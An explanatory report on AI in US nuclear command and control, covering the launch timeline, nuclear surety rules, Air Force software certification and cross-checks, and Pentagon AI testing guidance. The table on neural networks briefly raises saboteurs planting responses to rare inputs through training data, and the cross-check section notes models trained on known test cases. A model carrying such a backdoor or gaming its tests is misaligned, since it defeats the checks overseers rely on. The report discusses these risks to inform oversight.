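# Explainability and Testing Requirements for AI in Nuclear and Other High-Stakes Military Decisions

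## What AI would do in nuclear decisions, and what is asked of it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, links, procedures and people through which leaders receive warning, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. The United States is replacing much of its NC3 equipment, some of it decades old, and its officers have said publicly that they want artificial intelligence (AI) in the new system. Much of what they describe is decision-support software, which informs or advises the people making a decision but does not carry it out. Explainability and testing requirements are the conditions such software would have to meet before anyone relied on it. Most public rules and proposals on the subject are American.

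Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system. Satellites and radars watch for launches. Command posts in the Pentagon, in Omaha and aboard aircraft gather the warnings and issue orders. Phone lines, undersea cables and satellite links connect these posts to the silos, submarines and bombers. The system must meet an "always/never" requirement: a presidential launch order must always get through, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out or stopping nuclear operations) and force management (training, deployment and upkeep).

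### From launch to order

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders would have days or weeks to decide in some crises and only minutes in others. The shortest timeline in public discussion is for launch under attack. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, describes this as the option to fire American land-based missiles after Russian missiles have lifted off and before they arrive about thirty minutes later. The times in the table come from Blair's (2019) step-by-step reconstruction of that half hour in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, and are an expert's unofficial estimates. The last column shows where the AI tools under discussion would fit. STRATCOM is US Strategic Command, which runs nuclear operations, and NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

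| Minutes after launch | Step | What happens | Possible AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the missile's hot plume and send the data to NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon | Sensor processing |
| 4 | Assessment | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat | Data fusion |
| 4–9 | Conference | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach | Intelligence summaries |
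| 9–10 | Briefing | STRATCOM's commander sets out the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one | Option planning |
| 10–17 | Decision | The president deliberates; between minutes 10 and 15 ground radars pick up the missiles in flight | Updated fusion and summaries |
| 17–20 | Transmission | The president names an option and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order | Message routing |
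| 20–27 | Execution | Crews check the codes, and land-based missiles leave their silos | Outside decision support |

Maintenance and network defence run all the time and have no place on this clock.

The president deliberates for about seven minutes. According to Blair, advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who join listen passively unless the president asks for their views. They can give advice and the STRATCOM commander can explain the options, but only the president has the authority to order a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024). NTI adds that nobody can countermand the order if the warning proves false.

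Governments could respond to this pressure with better software or by changing the policy. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2019) warned that a president this rushed might fail to respond to a real attack or might respond to a false warning, and it proposed an option to delay the response. Decades earlier, in a critique published by the National Security Archive (2019), Carter administration officials accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but objected that policy should not require it. Anyone who justifies a tool by the minutes it saves is therefore treating the launch-under-attack timetable as fixed.

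### What is in use, planned or only discussed

Whether AI is already used in NC3 depends on how AI is defined. In rule-based software, programmers write the conditions, and the same input always gives the same output. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply.

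Nuclear systems have long used rule-based automation. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that early-warning systems use it to identify a missile's launch and trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. The Soviet Union took automation further with its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, which looked for radiation, seismic and air-pressure signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked for a live link to the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recount that if the system found no link, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

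The evidence for machine learning is patchier. NORAD has a tool called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, according to 2021 reporting cited by Mishra and Reiner. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) still describes the software's benefit as conditional on its success. Scharre and Depp (2026) single out only one nuclear use, network defence, as moving forward. They report that nuclear AI in general is "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The US military has used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in its operations in Iran.

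The most detailed public plan is for a data-fusion tool at the edge of NC3. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), it would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports and issue alerts with confidence scores. Data would have to reach the display within five seconds of arrival, preferably two. The alerts could go to an analyst, into a process that a human only supervises, or into an automated one. Bidders would have to show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. The published descriptions concern missile and space threats in general and do not mention nuclear decisions, but the timeline in Blair's reconstruction begins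 with a missile warning.

Other uses are publicly known only as intentions. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that his command was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools, and he hoped to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force spoke of using AI to predict equipment failures and spot trends in cyber threats. Mishra and Reiner, however, list predictive maintenance among existing uses, so its status is unclear.

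Language models would probably enter nuclear decisions through intelligence summaries. US agencies are piloting the models for general work, and Shanahan worries that text drafted far from any nuclear system could shape an assessment that later feeds nuclear planning, with no label to show where it came from. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, point to work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, and conclude that the integration of advanced AI is very likely under way. That inference looks too strong, because a laboratory can test a model on nuclear questions, or check it for dangerous knowledge, without anyone putting it in a warning centre. Two months later Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. This seems too strong in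 the other direction, since he also quotes Cotton's promise to Congress that STRATCOM would use AI to speed up decision-making. None of these accounts documents a language model in use within NC3.

Much less is public about other countries. Saltini and colleagues argue that China could adopt new technology faster than the United States or Russia because its system is simpler and it has no Cold War hardware to retrofit. Their argument is about what China could do and is not evidence that it has fielded anything.

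### Explainable, testable, auditable

Rose told the same audience that AI for NC3 should be "reliable and trustworthy", and that robust testing, validation and oversight could reduce the risks. Someone writing a contract or signing an approval needs terms like these defined as properties that a person can check.

Explainability is the degree to which a given person can learn why a system produced an output, in the time available and well enough to act on it. For example, a display could show a warning officer, before the four-minute report, that the software classed an object as a missile because of its speed and altitude, despite its odd shape. Even an excellent explanation would be useless to that officer if it took an engineer an afternoon to extract.

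Testability is the degree to which evaluators can check a system's behaviour against stated criteria. DIU's five-second limit is testable because an evaluator can feed in data and time the display. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that DIU also wants high-confidence notifications when the data is degraded. Evaluators can't test that requirement until someone states how degraded the data may be and how often a notification may be wrong.

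A system is auditable if an independent party can later reconstruct what it received, produced and displayed, and which version of the software was running. DIU's tool would have to keep several years of data for analysis after an event. That would preserve the inputs, but an investigator would also need to know the software version and what was on the operator's screen.

A tool can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a warning centre wants software that judges whether a group of tracks amounts to an attack. It could buy a short list of written rules. An officer could read off which rule had fired, so the tool would be explainable. But if the rules describe a mass attack, evaluators cannot stage one to try them on, and if the software keeps no log, nobody can check afterwards what it received. (Perimeter was much like this: its logic fits in a couple of sentences,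 and no one could rehearse the conditions it waited for.)

The centre might choose a narrower task, telling missiles from other objects, and buy a neural network trained on recordings of past launches. Evaluators could test it, at least for launches like the recorded ones, by holding back some of the recordings and counting its mistakes on them. But the network might not give the officer a usable reason for any single answer, and it might not keep a log. Alternatively, the centre could buy a language model that writes a paragraph on whether an attack is under way and stores every input, output, display and version number. An investigator could then reconstruct the whole episode, but the officer would still not know what had actually produced the paragraph, and the evaluators would have no collection of real nuclear attacks to test the model against.

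### What a human decision leaves open

Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, told worried listeners at the event TWZ covered that a human, the president, would always decide on nuclear use. Governments have made similar pledges. Such promises establish who gives the order, but they don't ensure that the president's picture of events is accurate. In Blair's reconstruction, the president's briefing rests on a confidence level based on other people's reading of sensor data. If faulty software had pushed that level from none to high, the president would still have full authority over the decision but would be basing it on an error.

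Neuman said that if the data is corrupted, there is no way to tell whether the output is right, so a human must be in the loop to make sure that it is. The human can do this only with some other source of information. An officer who sees the same corrupted feed, or a summary of it, is no better able to judge the output than the machine is. In the present system, ground radars provide a second source. They detect the missiles some minutes after the satellites do and work on a different physical principle. A fusion tool that combined both sources into a single score could hide a disagreement between them, which is what an officer would most need to see.

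Time pressure also weakens the human check. Shanahan writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, and leaders may not know that AI was involved at all. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Agahi draws a warning from a non-nuclear conflict, the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. She cites the strike of 28 February on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of what can happen when forces do not adequately verify the intelligence behind an assessment. The case is only loosely comparable to nuclear warning, but in both settings the person who approves an action depends on work they cannot redo.

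### The dispute over letting AI in

At a public debate in January 2025, recounted in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI to support nuclear decisions. She said that a missile needs at most half an hour to reach its target, and that every minute staff spend working out what is happening leaves the president less time to decide. Software that classifies objects and works out flight paths faster would, she argued, "expand the decision space". She saw no reason to refuse AI here when the military trusts it with satellite images and intercepted messages elsewhere. Cotton, Neuman and Rose hold versions of this view. Rivals' use of AI gives their successors a further reason to hold it. Adm. Richard Correll, who now leads STRATCOM, warned in August 2026 that adversaries' AI could itself shorten the time for decisions, Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM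 Commander* (2026) reports.

AI could save time mostly in the roughly eight minutes between the first satellite detection and the briefing. It could not speed up confirmation by ground radars, which on Blair's figures detect the missiles at minute 10 at the earliest. The time saved helps only if the president can use it to deliberate. If everyone simply moves faster, the president decides sooner and on less evidence. Shanahan thinks the dangers of a significantly faster nuclear timetable probably outweigh the benefits.

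Mineiro's opponent was Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons. He objected that machine learning needs examples, and there are none of nuclear war. He argued that AI systems fail in situations unlike their training examples, as a nuclear crisis would be. Worse, a tool might perform well through years of peace, win its operators' confidence, and then fail in a crisis. Even self-driving cars, which have abundant data, sometimes kill people. Scharre said that nuclear command needs "zero tolerance for failures" and that AI is nowhere near meeting that standard.

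Scharre's argument is strongest for the question "is this an attack?" and weaker for "is this a missile?", because test flights and other launches provide recorded infrared signatures that a tool can compare with a new one. Agahi similarly argues that AI may detect launches well but may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. Zero tolerance is also hard to use as a requirement, because no finite number of trials can show that a system never fails. The human operators and older software already in place would not meet it either.

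Scharre is less absolute outside the debate, and he and Depp have written of opportunities as well as risks. That is close to Shanahan's view that AI may be introduced function by function. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. He considers language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, and he would accept an outright ban if an evaluation found that the combined effects of AI were bad enough. Those combined effects are hard to judge because a small error in a conventional surveillance system can travel through several others before it reaches a nuclear assessment. A series of separate approvals, each of them reasonable, could therefore produce a system that nobody has assessed as a whole. Shanahan proposes studying the adjacent systems too, but concedes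 that no current model or simulation captures the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

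## Safety rules for nuclear weapon software, and where they stop

Before setting requirements for an AI tool, a program office must determine whether the tool falls under nuclear surety, the US safety, security and control measures against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If it does, the developer must follow detailed rules on code and testing, and a separate organisation must check the most sensitive parts. Software that only informs a decision probably falls outside these rules, even if a president comes to depend on it heavily.

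### The four surety standards

Instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), sets four standards. The armed forces must have positive measures to prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from weapons involved in accidents or incidents, or from jettisoned weapons;
2. deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
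3. inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps without authority.

The mention of digital means is new. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, Deborah Rosenblum, the official who presented the change, said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The old fourth standard, in the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996), required only "adequate security" of the weapons. Existing service rules stay in force until each service revises them, and the Air Force's software manual still uses the old wording.

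All four standards concern what happens to the weapon. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning, the crews would be acting at the direction of competent authority, so on a plain reading the launch would breach none of the standards. The standards serve the "never" half of the "always/never" requirement, which covers accidents and launches without an order but not mistaken orders.

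Each service turns the standards into working rules. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), the services must certify software that affects nuclear surety and keep a list of what they have certified. The Air Force's detailed rules are in DAFMAN 91-119, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), last changed in August 2022. The manual also applies to the Space Force, which buys missile-tracking software, until that service publishes its own guidance. The nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which requirements apply to each system.

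### What the Air Force software manual covers

Paragraph 2.2 applies mainly to software that receives, stores, processes or transmits data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It also applies to programmable chips that do the same work. Software written specially to control essential systems in weapon facilities is covered too, except for some established commercial products and software whose failure could not harm safety. The manual also covers certain test software and, in paragraph 2.2.5, any software that interfaces with the other covered software.

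The definition of software includes configuration files, external parameters and data files that affect how a weapon system operates, so a developer could not exempt a neural network from the rules by calling its learned weights data.

Most of the requirements protect critical signals. A critical signal is an action or message that deliberately helps to ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. Examples are the code that unlocks a warhead, the ignition of a missile's motors, the release of a bomb from an aircraft, and the safing command. Each signal starts with what the manual calls human intent, which is an authorised person's action to engage the function. For a safing command, the manual treats the intent as implicit. Program offices must trace every signal from that action, through every component it passes through, to its effect on the weapon. A component affects safety only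 if it can interpret the signal or alter it harmfully. A converter that passes on an encrypted prearm message can do neither, so it doesn't affect safety.

Paragraph 8.11 sets the rules on human intent. Designers should avoid systems that proceed unless somebody stops them, such as one that prearms a weapon unless the operator throws a switch. Before the final launch or release signal, the software needs two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. Until the moment of launch or release, a single action must be enough to withdraw consent, and the software must then cancel the signals it has issued. It must also treat an unrecoverable failure as a withdrawal of consent.

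These rules make it very hard for software to start a launch by itself, but two affirmations satisfy paragraph 8.11 even if both people have bad information. It also matters for NC3 that the manual generally treats a launch signal's failure to get through as a reliability problem, but treats a cancellation's failure to get through as a safety problem.

### How a cross-check works

The Department of the Air Force has three levels of checking. The lightest is Nuclear Safety Regression Testing, which developers can do themselves to confirm that an update has not disturbed the critical signals. In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), a separate organisation checks that the software meets its safety requirements. In a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the checkers must also establish that the software does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety, and they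 must allow for possible sabotage. Components that initiate, validate or could alter a critical signal should go through an NSCCA, as should anything that shares memory with a component able to affect one of these signals.

The work runs roughly as follows:

1. **Choosing the checkers.** The program office picks an organisation that is independent of the developer in management, money and technique, and the Safety Center approves the choice. The two may not belong to the same company. A former checker cannot join the development team for at least three years.
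2. **Writing the requirements.** The checkers derive safety objectives from the rules allocated to the system, break them down into specific requirements and design procedures to check each one. They also write their own procedures for finding sabotage and unintended actions. The Safety Center approves the plan before they carry it out.
3. **Assembling the tools.** The checkers build their own copy of the development and testing environment, going to the original suppliers for whatever they can. They keep code, tools and procedures in a secure record system in which nobody can disown a change.
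4. **Examining and running the software.** They evaluate the source code, then run the software on production-equivalent hardware or a proven simulation of it, with data that represents real operations. They must verify that it performs authorised functions only when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else".
5. **Reporting faults.** Their reports must not let the developer work out which procedure found a fault. Apparent sabotage goes directly to the Safety Center.
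6. **Comparing the files.** The checkers rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit for bit, with the version the developer delivered. This ties their findings to the actual file that units will receive.

The checkers then send their report directly to the Safety Center. They never share their methods or plans with the developer, presumably so that nobody can build software just to pass the tests. This precaution would be just as useful with AI, because a developer who knows the test cases can train a model on them.

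### How a neural network would fare

A deployed neural network consists of a fairly short program and a file of weights. The weights are numbers, sometimes billions of them, set during training, and they determine how the program turns an input into an output. The Air Force wrote its manual for conventional code and does not mention machine learning in it, so the readings in the table are interpretations, not official rulings. They assume the network is on the path of a critical signal, where the rules apply in full.

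| Paragraph | Requirement | Reading for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | Software cannot modify its own instructions or those of another application | **Could meet.** Frozen weights do not change in use. A model that writes and runs new code would fail |
| 9.2 | Developers use Ada, C or C++, and nothing compiles during execution | **Could meet**, if developers write the running program in one of these languages |
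| 8.15.1 | No unused code; the preferred proof is a test that runs every statement | **Could meet on paper.** A simple network runs the same statements for every input, so the test reveals almost nothing about the weights |
| 8.16.2 | No random or otherwise unpredictable order of execution, in software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands | **Could meet** with fixed weights on fixed hardware. A language model that picks its words partly at random would probably fail |
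| 4.4.3.1 | Source code should be intelligible and easily audited | **Strains.** Auditors can read the program, but the weights do not show them what rule the network follows |
| 8.2.1.1 | Developers trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of code | **Strains.** No single weight or group of weights corresponds to a requirement |
| 4.6.4 | The software performs only authorised functions | **Strains.** Checkers cannot try every input, and a saboteur could use the training data to plant a response to a rare one |
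| 8.2.9 | Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if the source code is available and they have fully reviewed it | **Open**, because "source code" could mean the program, the weights or the training data. A model whose maker withholds all of these fails |
| 4.6.2 | Checkers rebuild the software and compare it bit for bit | **Open.** Copying the weight file gives a perfect match; training the network again would rarely do so |
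| 9.6.2 | No general-purpose computer in a component that affects critical signals | **Depends on size.** A small network could run on a dedicated chip. A large language model on ordinary servers would fail |

How the manual applies to a weight file depends on how the file is classified. If it counts as source code, reviewers must be able to understand it, and with present methods they mostly can't. It could instead count as the product of source code, like the file a compiler makes from a programmer's text. The manual does cover the products of automatic translation, and reviewers can at least read the training program and sample the training data. But a compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, and nobody wrote the rule that training produces. Treating the weights as plain data would make the file comparison easy, but the checkers would still have to establish what the network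 does, because the manual also covers data files that affect operations.

Intelligible code is only a recommendation, because paragraph 4.4.3.1 uses "should" and not "shall", but a developer who doesn't follow it may still be unable to show compliance. Paragraph 4.4.3, directly above it, requires the program office to provide all the data needed to verify compliance. The results should prove that this data lets the checkers determine compliance "conclusively". If a network's behaviour on untried inputs is unknown, more data might never let them do so.

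Some memory chips spread wear by moving data around. This undermines earlier checks, so the Air Force manual bans the technique in memory that could affect critical signals, unless the developer has tested every possible combination of addresses. Following this precedent, a developer could in principle justify a tiny neural network with a few coarse inputs by testing every possible input. A network that reads infrared images has far too many possible inputs to test this way. A program office can also apply for a deviation, which is formal permission not to meet a requirement. So the manual does not prohibit neural networks, but it would make one that handles critical signals very hard to certify.

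### Software that only informs

Most of the tools in Blair's launch timeline would be used before the president gives an order. Critical signals start with an authorised person's action, so the manual probably does not cover software that helps that person decide.

The closest precedent is a note on aircraft mission planning software in paragraph 3.1.5.6.2. The software, which planners use to prepare targeting data, needs no nuclear safety certification because an operator establishes human intent by entering the data into the weapon system. Once the data has been entered, a component inside the aircraft that passes it on should go through an NSATE. By this logic, a program that drafted strike options for STRATCOM's commander would not need certification if people entered the chosen option into the weapon system themselves.

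The narrow reading looks stronger, though someone could argue for a wider one. Paragraph 2.2.1 mentions software that processes data to "target" or "authorize" the use of a weapon, and an option-planning tool arguably does the former. But the paragraph depends on the definitions in chapter 3, where authorising means entering an unlocking code and where the planning exemption appears. The Safety Center has the final say, so a program office would do well to ask it for a written determination rather than decide for itself.

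The rules stop at human action for good reasons. A cross-check is feasible because it covers a limited set of components that a separate team can study down to the code. If the rules applied to every computer whose output might influence a president, they would cover intelligence databases and weather forecasting systems. The exemption also assumes that a person who enters data can check it. An operator can compare a list of coordinates with a written order, but a warning officer who has only a fused score may have no such check.

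Elsewhere, the Department of the Air Force treats merging data as especially sensitive. If a weapon system combines two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles, such as an inertial system and a radar, the sources may need no NSATE, but the software that merges their data would most likely need a full cross-check. A warning tool that merged satellite and ground-radar data would have a similar role, yet the manual probably requires no scrutiny of it because it affects no critical signal.

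The interface clause narrows the gap a little. If a decision-support tool sends data straight into certified software, the manual covers it under paragraph 2.2.5, and the Safety Center can require regression testing. Those tests would show whether the connection could set off a critical signal or block a safing command, but not whether the tool's advice was good. A tool whose output goes only to a screen or into a spoken briefing has no such interface. Software that can affect critical signals may also send status information to frequently updated tools but may not accept messages from them.

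Message routing, which Maj. Gen. Neuman wanted AI to do, is harder to classify. A router that relays an encrypted order without being able to read or alter it has no safety impact as the manual defines it, and a delay is not a safety concern unless the signal is a safing command. But if the order counts as a critical signal and the developer wrote the router specifically for the weapon system, the router should still go through an NSATE. Predictive maintenance software needs an NSATE if it tests a critical component before installation, but a program that scans repair records for trends probably doesn't.

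### Whether other rules cover warning systems

The Air Force's wider surety policy does not fill the gap. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon and a means of delivering it, together with specialised support equipment, facilities, procedures and people. Warning satellites and radars do not fit easily into that definition, and the policy does not mention AI. Its companion manual on system design, DAFMAN 91-118 (Department of the Air Force, 2023), limits certification to designs and changes that affect nuclear surety. Program offices must consult another instruction, DAFI 91-101, for details of what needs certifying.

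Nuclear command and control has its own Department of Defense directive, S-5210.81, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Command and Control, Safety, and Security*. The directive is classified and may contain requirements for warning or decision software. The published surety rules appear not to cover such software, but outsiders cannot conclude from this that it is unregulated.

A program office could still write parts of the cross-check into a contract. Independent checkers, secret test procedures and a bit-for-bit comparison of the weight file would all work for a model whose weights nobody can interpret. But the checkers would need another source for their requirements, because surety objectives concern what a weapon may do, while a warning tool needs a definition of a correct warning and a limit on how often it may be wrong.

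### The rewrite

The Air Force began to rewrite DAFMAN 91-119 in 2025. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that the Safety Center brought together more than 80 specialists from the service, industry and elsewhere in government for three days to give acquisition programs more flexibility and keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements. Col. Andrew Lazar, who led the division, told participants that his team would help systems comply "without slowing you down". The session took place in early June, and publication was expected later in 2025, according to a U.S. Air Force photo caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

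No new edition appears to have come out on that schedule. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications website still had the August 2022 edition. Neither announcement mentions AI, so it is not publicly known whether the new text will deal with learned models. A few added sentences could settle the status of a weight file. Including warning and planning tools would take a larger change, because the rules would have to cover software that acts before any authorised person does.

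## Military AI rules and proposals for nuclear use

The surety rules probably don't cover software that only informs a decision, so a program office would have to look for requirements in the general rules on military AI. Those rules and proposals include a Pentagon directive that binds the department, a guidebook that only advises its testers, a joint statement by two presidents that is a political promise, and a bill that has no effect unless it becomes law. Several of these documents call for testing, records or some form of explanation, but none specifies a maximum error rate for a nuclear warning or planning tool, or how quickly an officer must be able to get an explanation from it.

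### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main binding rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in 2023. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the two reviews that the directive requires for autonomous weapons. Before formal development starts, a senior panel must verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. The panel also checks the test plans, which must cover realistic conditions and possible enemy interference. Before fielding, a second review checks whether the testing was adequate and complete. By then, the developer must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also calls for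 technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

The directive probably does not cover decision-support tools. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and prioritise them first. A tool that classifies missile tracks for a warning officer fits neither definition. A program that ranks targets for STRATCOM's planners is closer to the second, because it prioritises targets, but it is not part of a weapon. In any case, the directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review.

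Its central requirement, for "appropriate levels of human judgment," has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons may be changing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 that month, telling the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days. That deadline had passed by the end of September 2026, so anyone applying the 2023 text should check for a new edition. The House Armed Services Committee also included a section in its 2027 defence bill on updating the policy for "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems". That heading is broad enough to include software that is not part of a weapon, but a heading alone is weak evidence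 of what the new policy would cover.

### The Pentagon's advice to testers

The February 2025 guidebook is broader than the directive. It applies to any system that contains machine learning, so a test team could use it for a warning tool. But it is only guidance, it covers testing during development, and it leaves most of the detail on generative AI to a later edition. The Department of Defense describes the testing of generative models as a discipline "still in its infancy". It treats rule-based AI as ordinary software for testing purposes.

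Much of the advice follows from the difficulty of predicting how a neural network will perform in untested conditions. Testers usually measure performance across a spread of conditions and estimate what happens in between. That works for an aircraft, whose behaviour changes smoothly except at known points such as the speed of sound. But a neural network may be right at two neighbouring test points and wrong between them, and no theory predicts where it will fail. If a missile classifier does well under 20 and 40 per cent cloud cover, for example, testers cannot safely assume that it will do well at 30 per cent.

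The Department of Defense warns that standard statistical designs tend to overestimate how predictable AI systems are. It advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because the worst case requires different methods. One is a directed search for failures, in which each result determines the next input. The tools for this search need an accredited simulation of the environment. Another option is formal methods, which use mathematical proof to bound a model's output. Researchers have proved such bounds for one simple type of network but had trouble scaling the approach up.

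On explanation, the department is blunt that people cannot know why many modern models give the answers they do. It offers diagnostic methods that give partial insight. Four of them rank the inputs by their influence on the output:

- **Drop column:** developers retrain the model without one input, such as an object's altitude, and see how far the answers change.
- **Saliency map:** they estimate how steeply the output changes when each input changes slightly.
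- **Shapley values:** they add an input to every possible combination of the others, retraining each time, and average the effect.
- **Permutation:** they replace one input's values with random ones in the training data and see how much the predictions suffer.

As the department describes these methods, all but the saliency map involve retraining the model, so they suit a laboratory, but an officer who has to report within four minutes of a launch could not use them. Another method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It needs no retraining but works best on continuous numbers, so it would suit a tool that gives a probability better than one that reports confidence only as none, medium or high.

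The guidebook also includes metamorphic testing, a method for cases in which nobody knows the correct answer, which are common in warning. Evaluators change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none. For example, they might feed a fusion tool the same tracks in a different order. If the threat assessment changed, they would have found a fault without knowing which assessment was right.

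The Department of Defense wants the results gathered in an assurance package, a set of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The package should show that the system dependably does its job and avoids undesirable behaviour, and that its users will employ it correctly. How much evidence is enough depends on the risks and on whose trust the developer needs. This is sensible for a book covering everything from logistics to weapons, but it leaves each program office to decide what standard a system must meet.

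Operational testing comes later and involves typical users working in realistic conditions. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers this testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It is not specific to nuclear decisions.

### What "traceable" means

In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be traceable. The department takes this to mean that relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This is looser than the word "traceable" suggests, which is that someone could trace an output back to its causes. The recommended evidence is model cards, which describe a model's type, purpose and known weaknesses, and data cards, which describe where its training data came from.

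A developer could supply excellent cards for a tool whose individual outputs nobody can explain. An investigator could learn from the cards which data shaped the model, but not what an officer saw at a particular moment. The program office would need run-time monitoring to record that. The guidebook recommends considering such monitoring and compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder. Developers often remove diagnostic equipment before fielding to save weight, power or cooling. The department suggests keeping it in AI systems because retraining changes a model's performance by an unpredictable amount.

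The principles are a policy that the Pentagon can change by itself. A Senate bill described below would tie the department to the principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025" and require it to publish any revision 30 days before the change took effect. If the bill became law, rewriting the principles would not loosen the department's legal duty.

### More speed and a smaller test office

Since 2025 the administration has pushed for faster adoption of military AI while shrinking the office that oversees realistic testing of major systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, cut to 46 people. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

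Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. NSPM-11 also directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The House bill includes a framework to speed up security approval and deployment of AI models on the Pentagon's general platforms (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee's version directs the Pentagon to deploy AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps) "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

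None of these measures requires anyone to put a new model into NC3. They matter because of Shanahan's worry about text drafted outside nuclear systems. A model approved in weeks for office work could influence a nuclear assessment without going through a review meant for nuclear use.

### What Congress has passed

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 is the clearest nuclear provision already in law. Its key principle, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, is that AI should not compromise the rule of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The provision is a statement of policy and protects the step after the president decides, much as the surety standards do.

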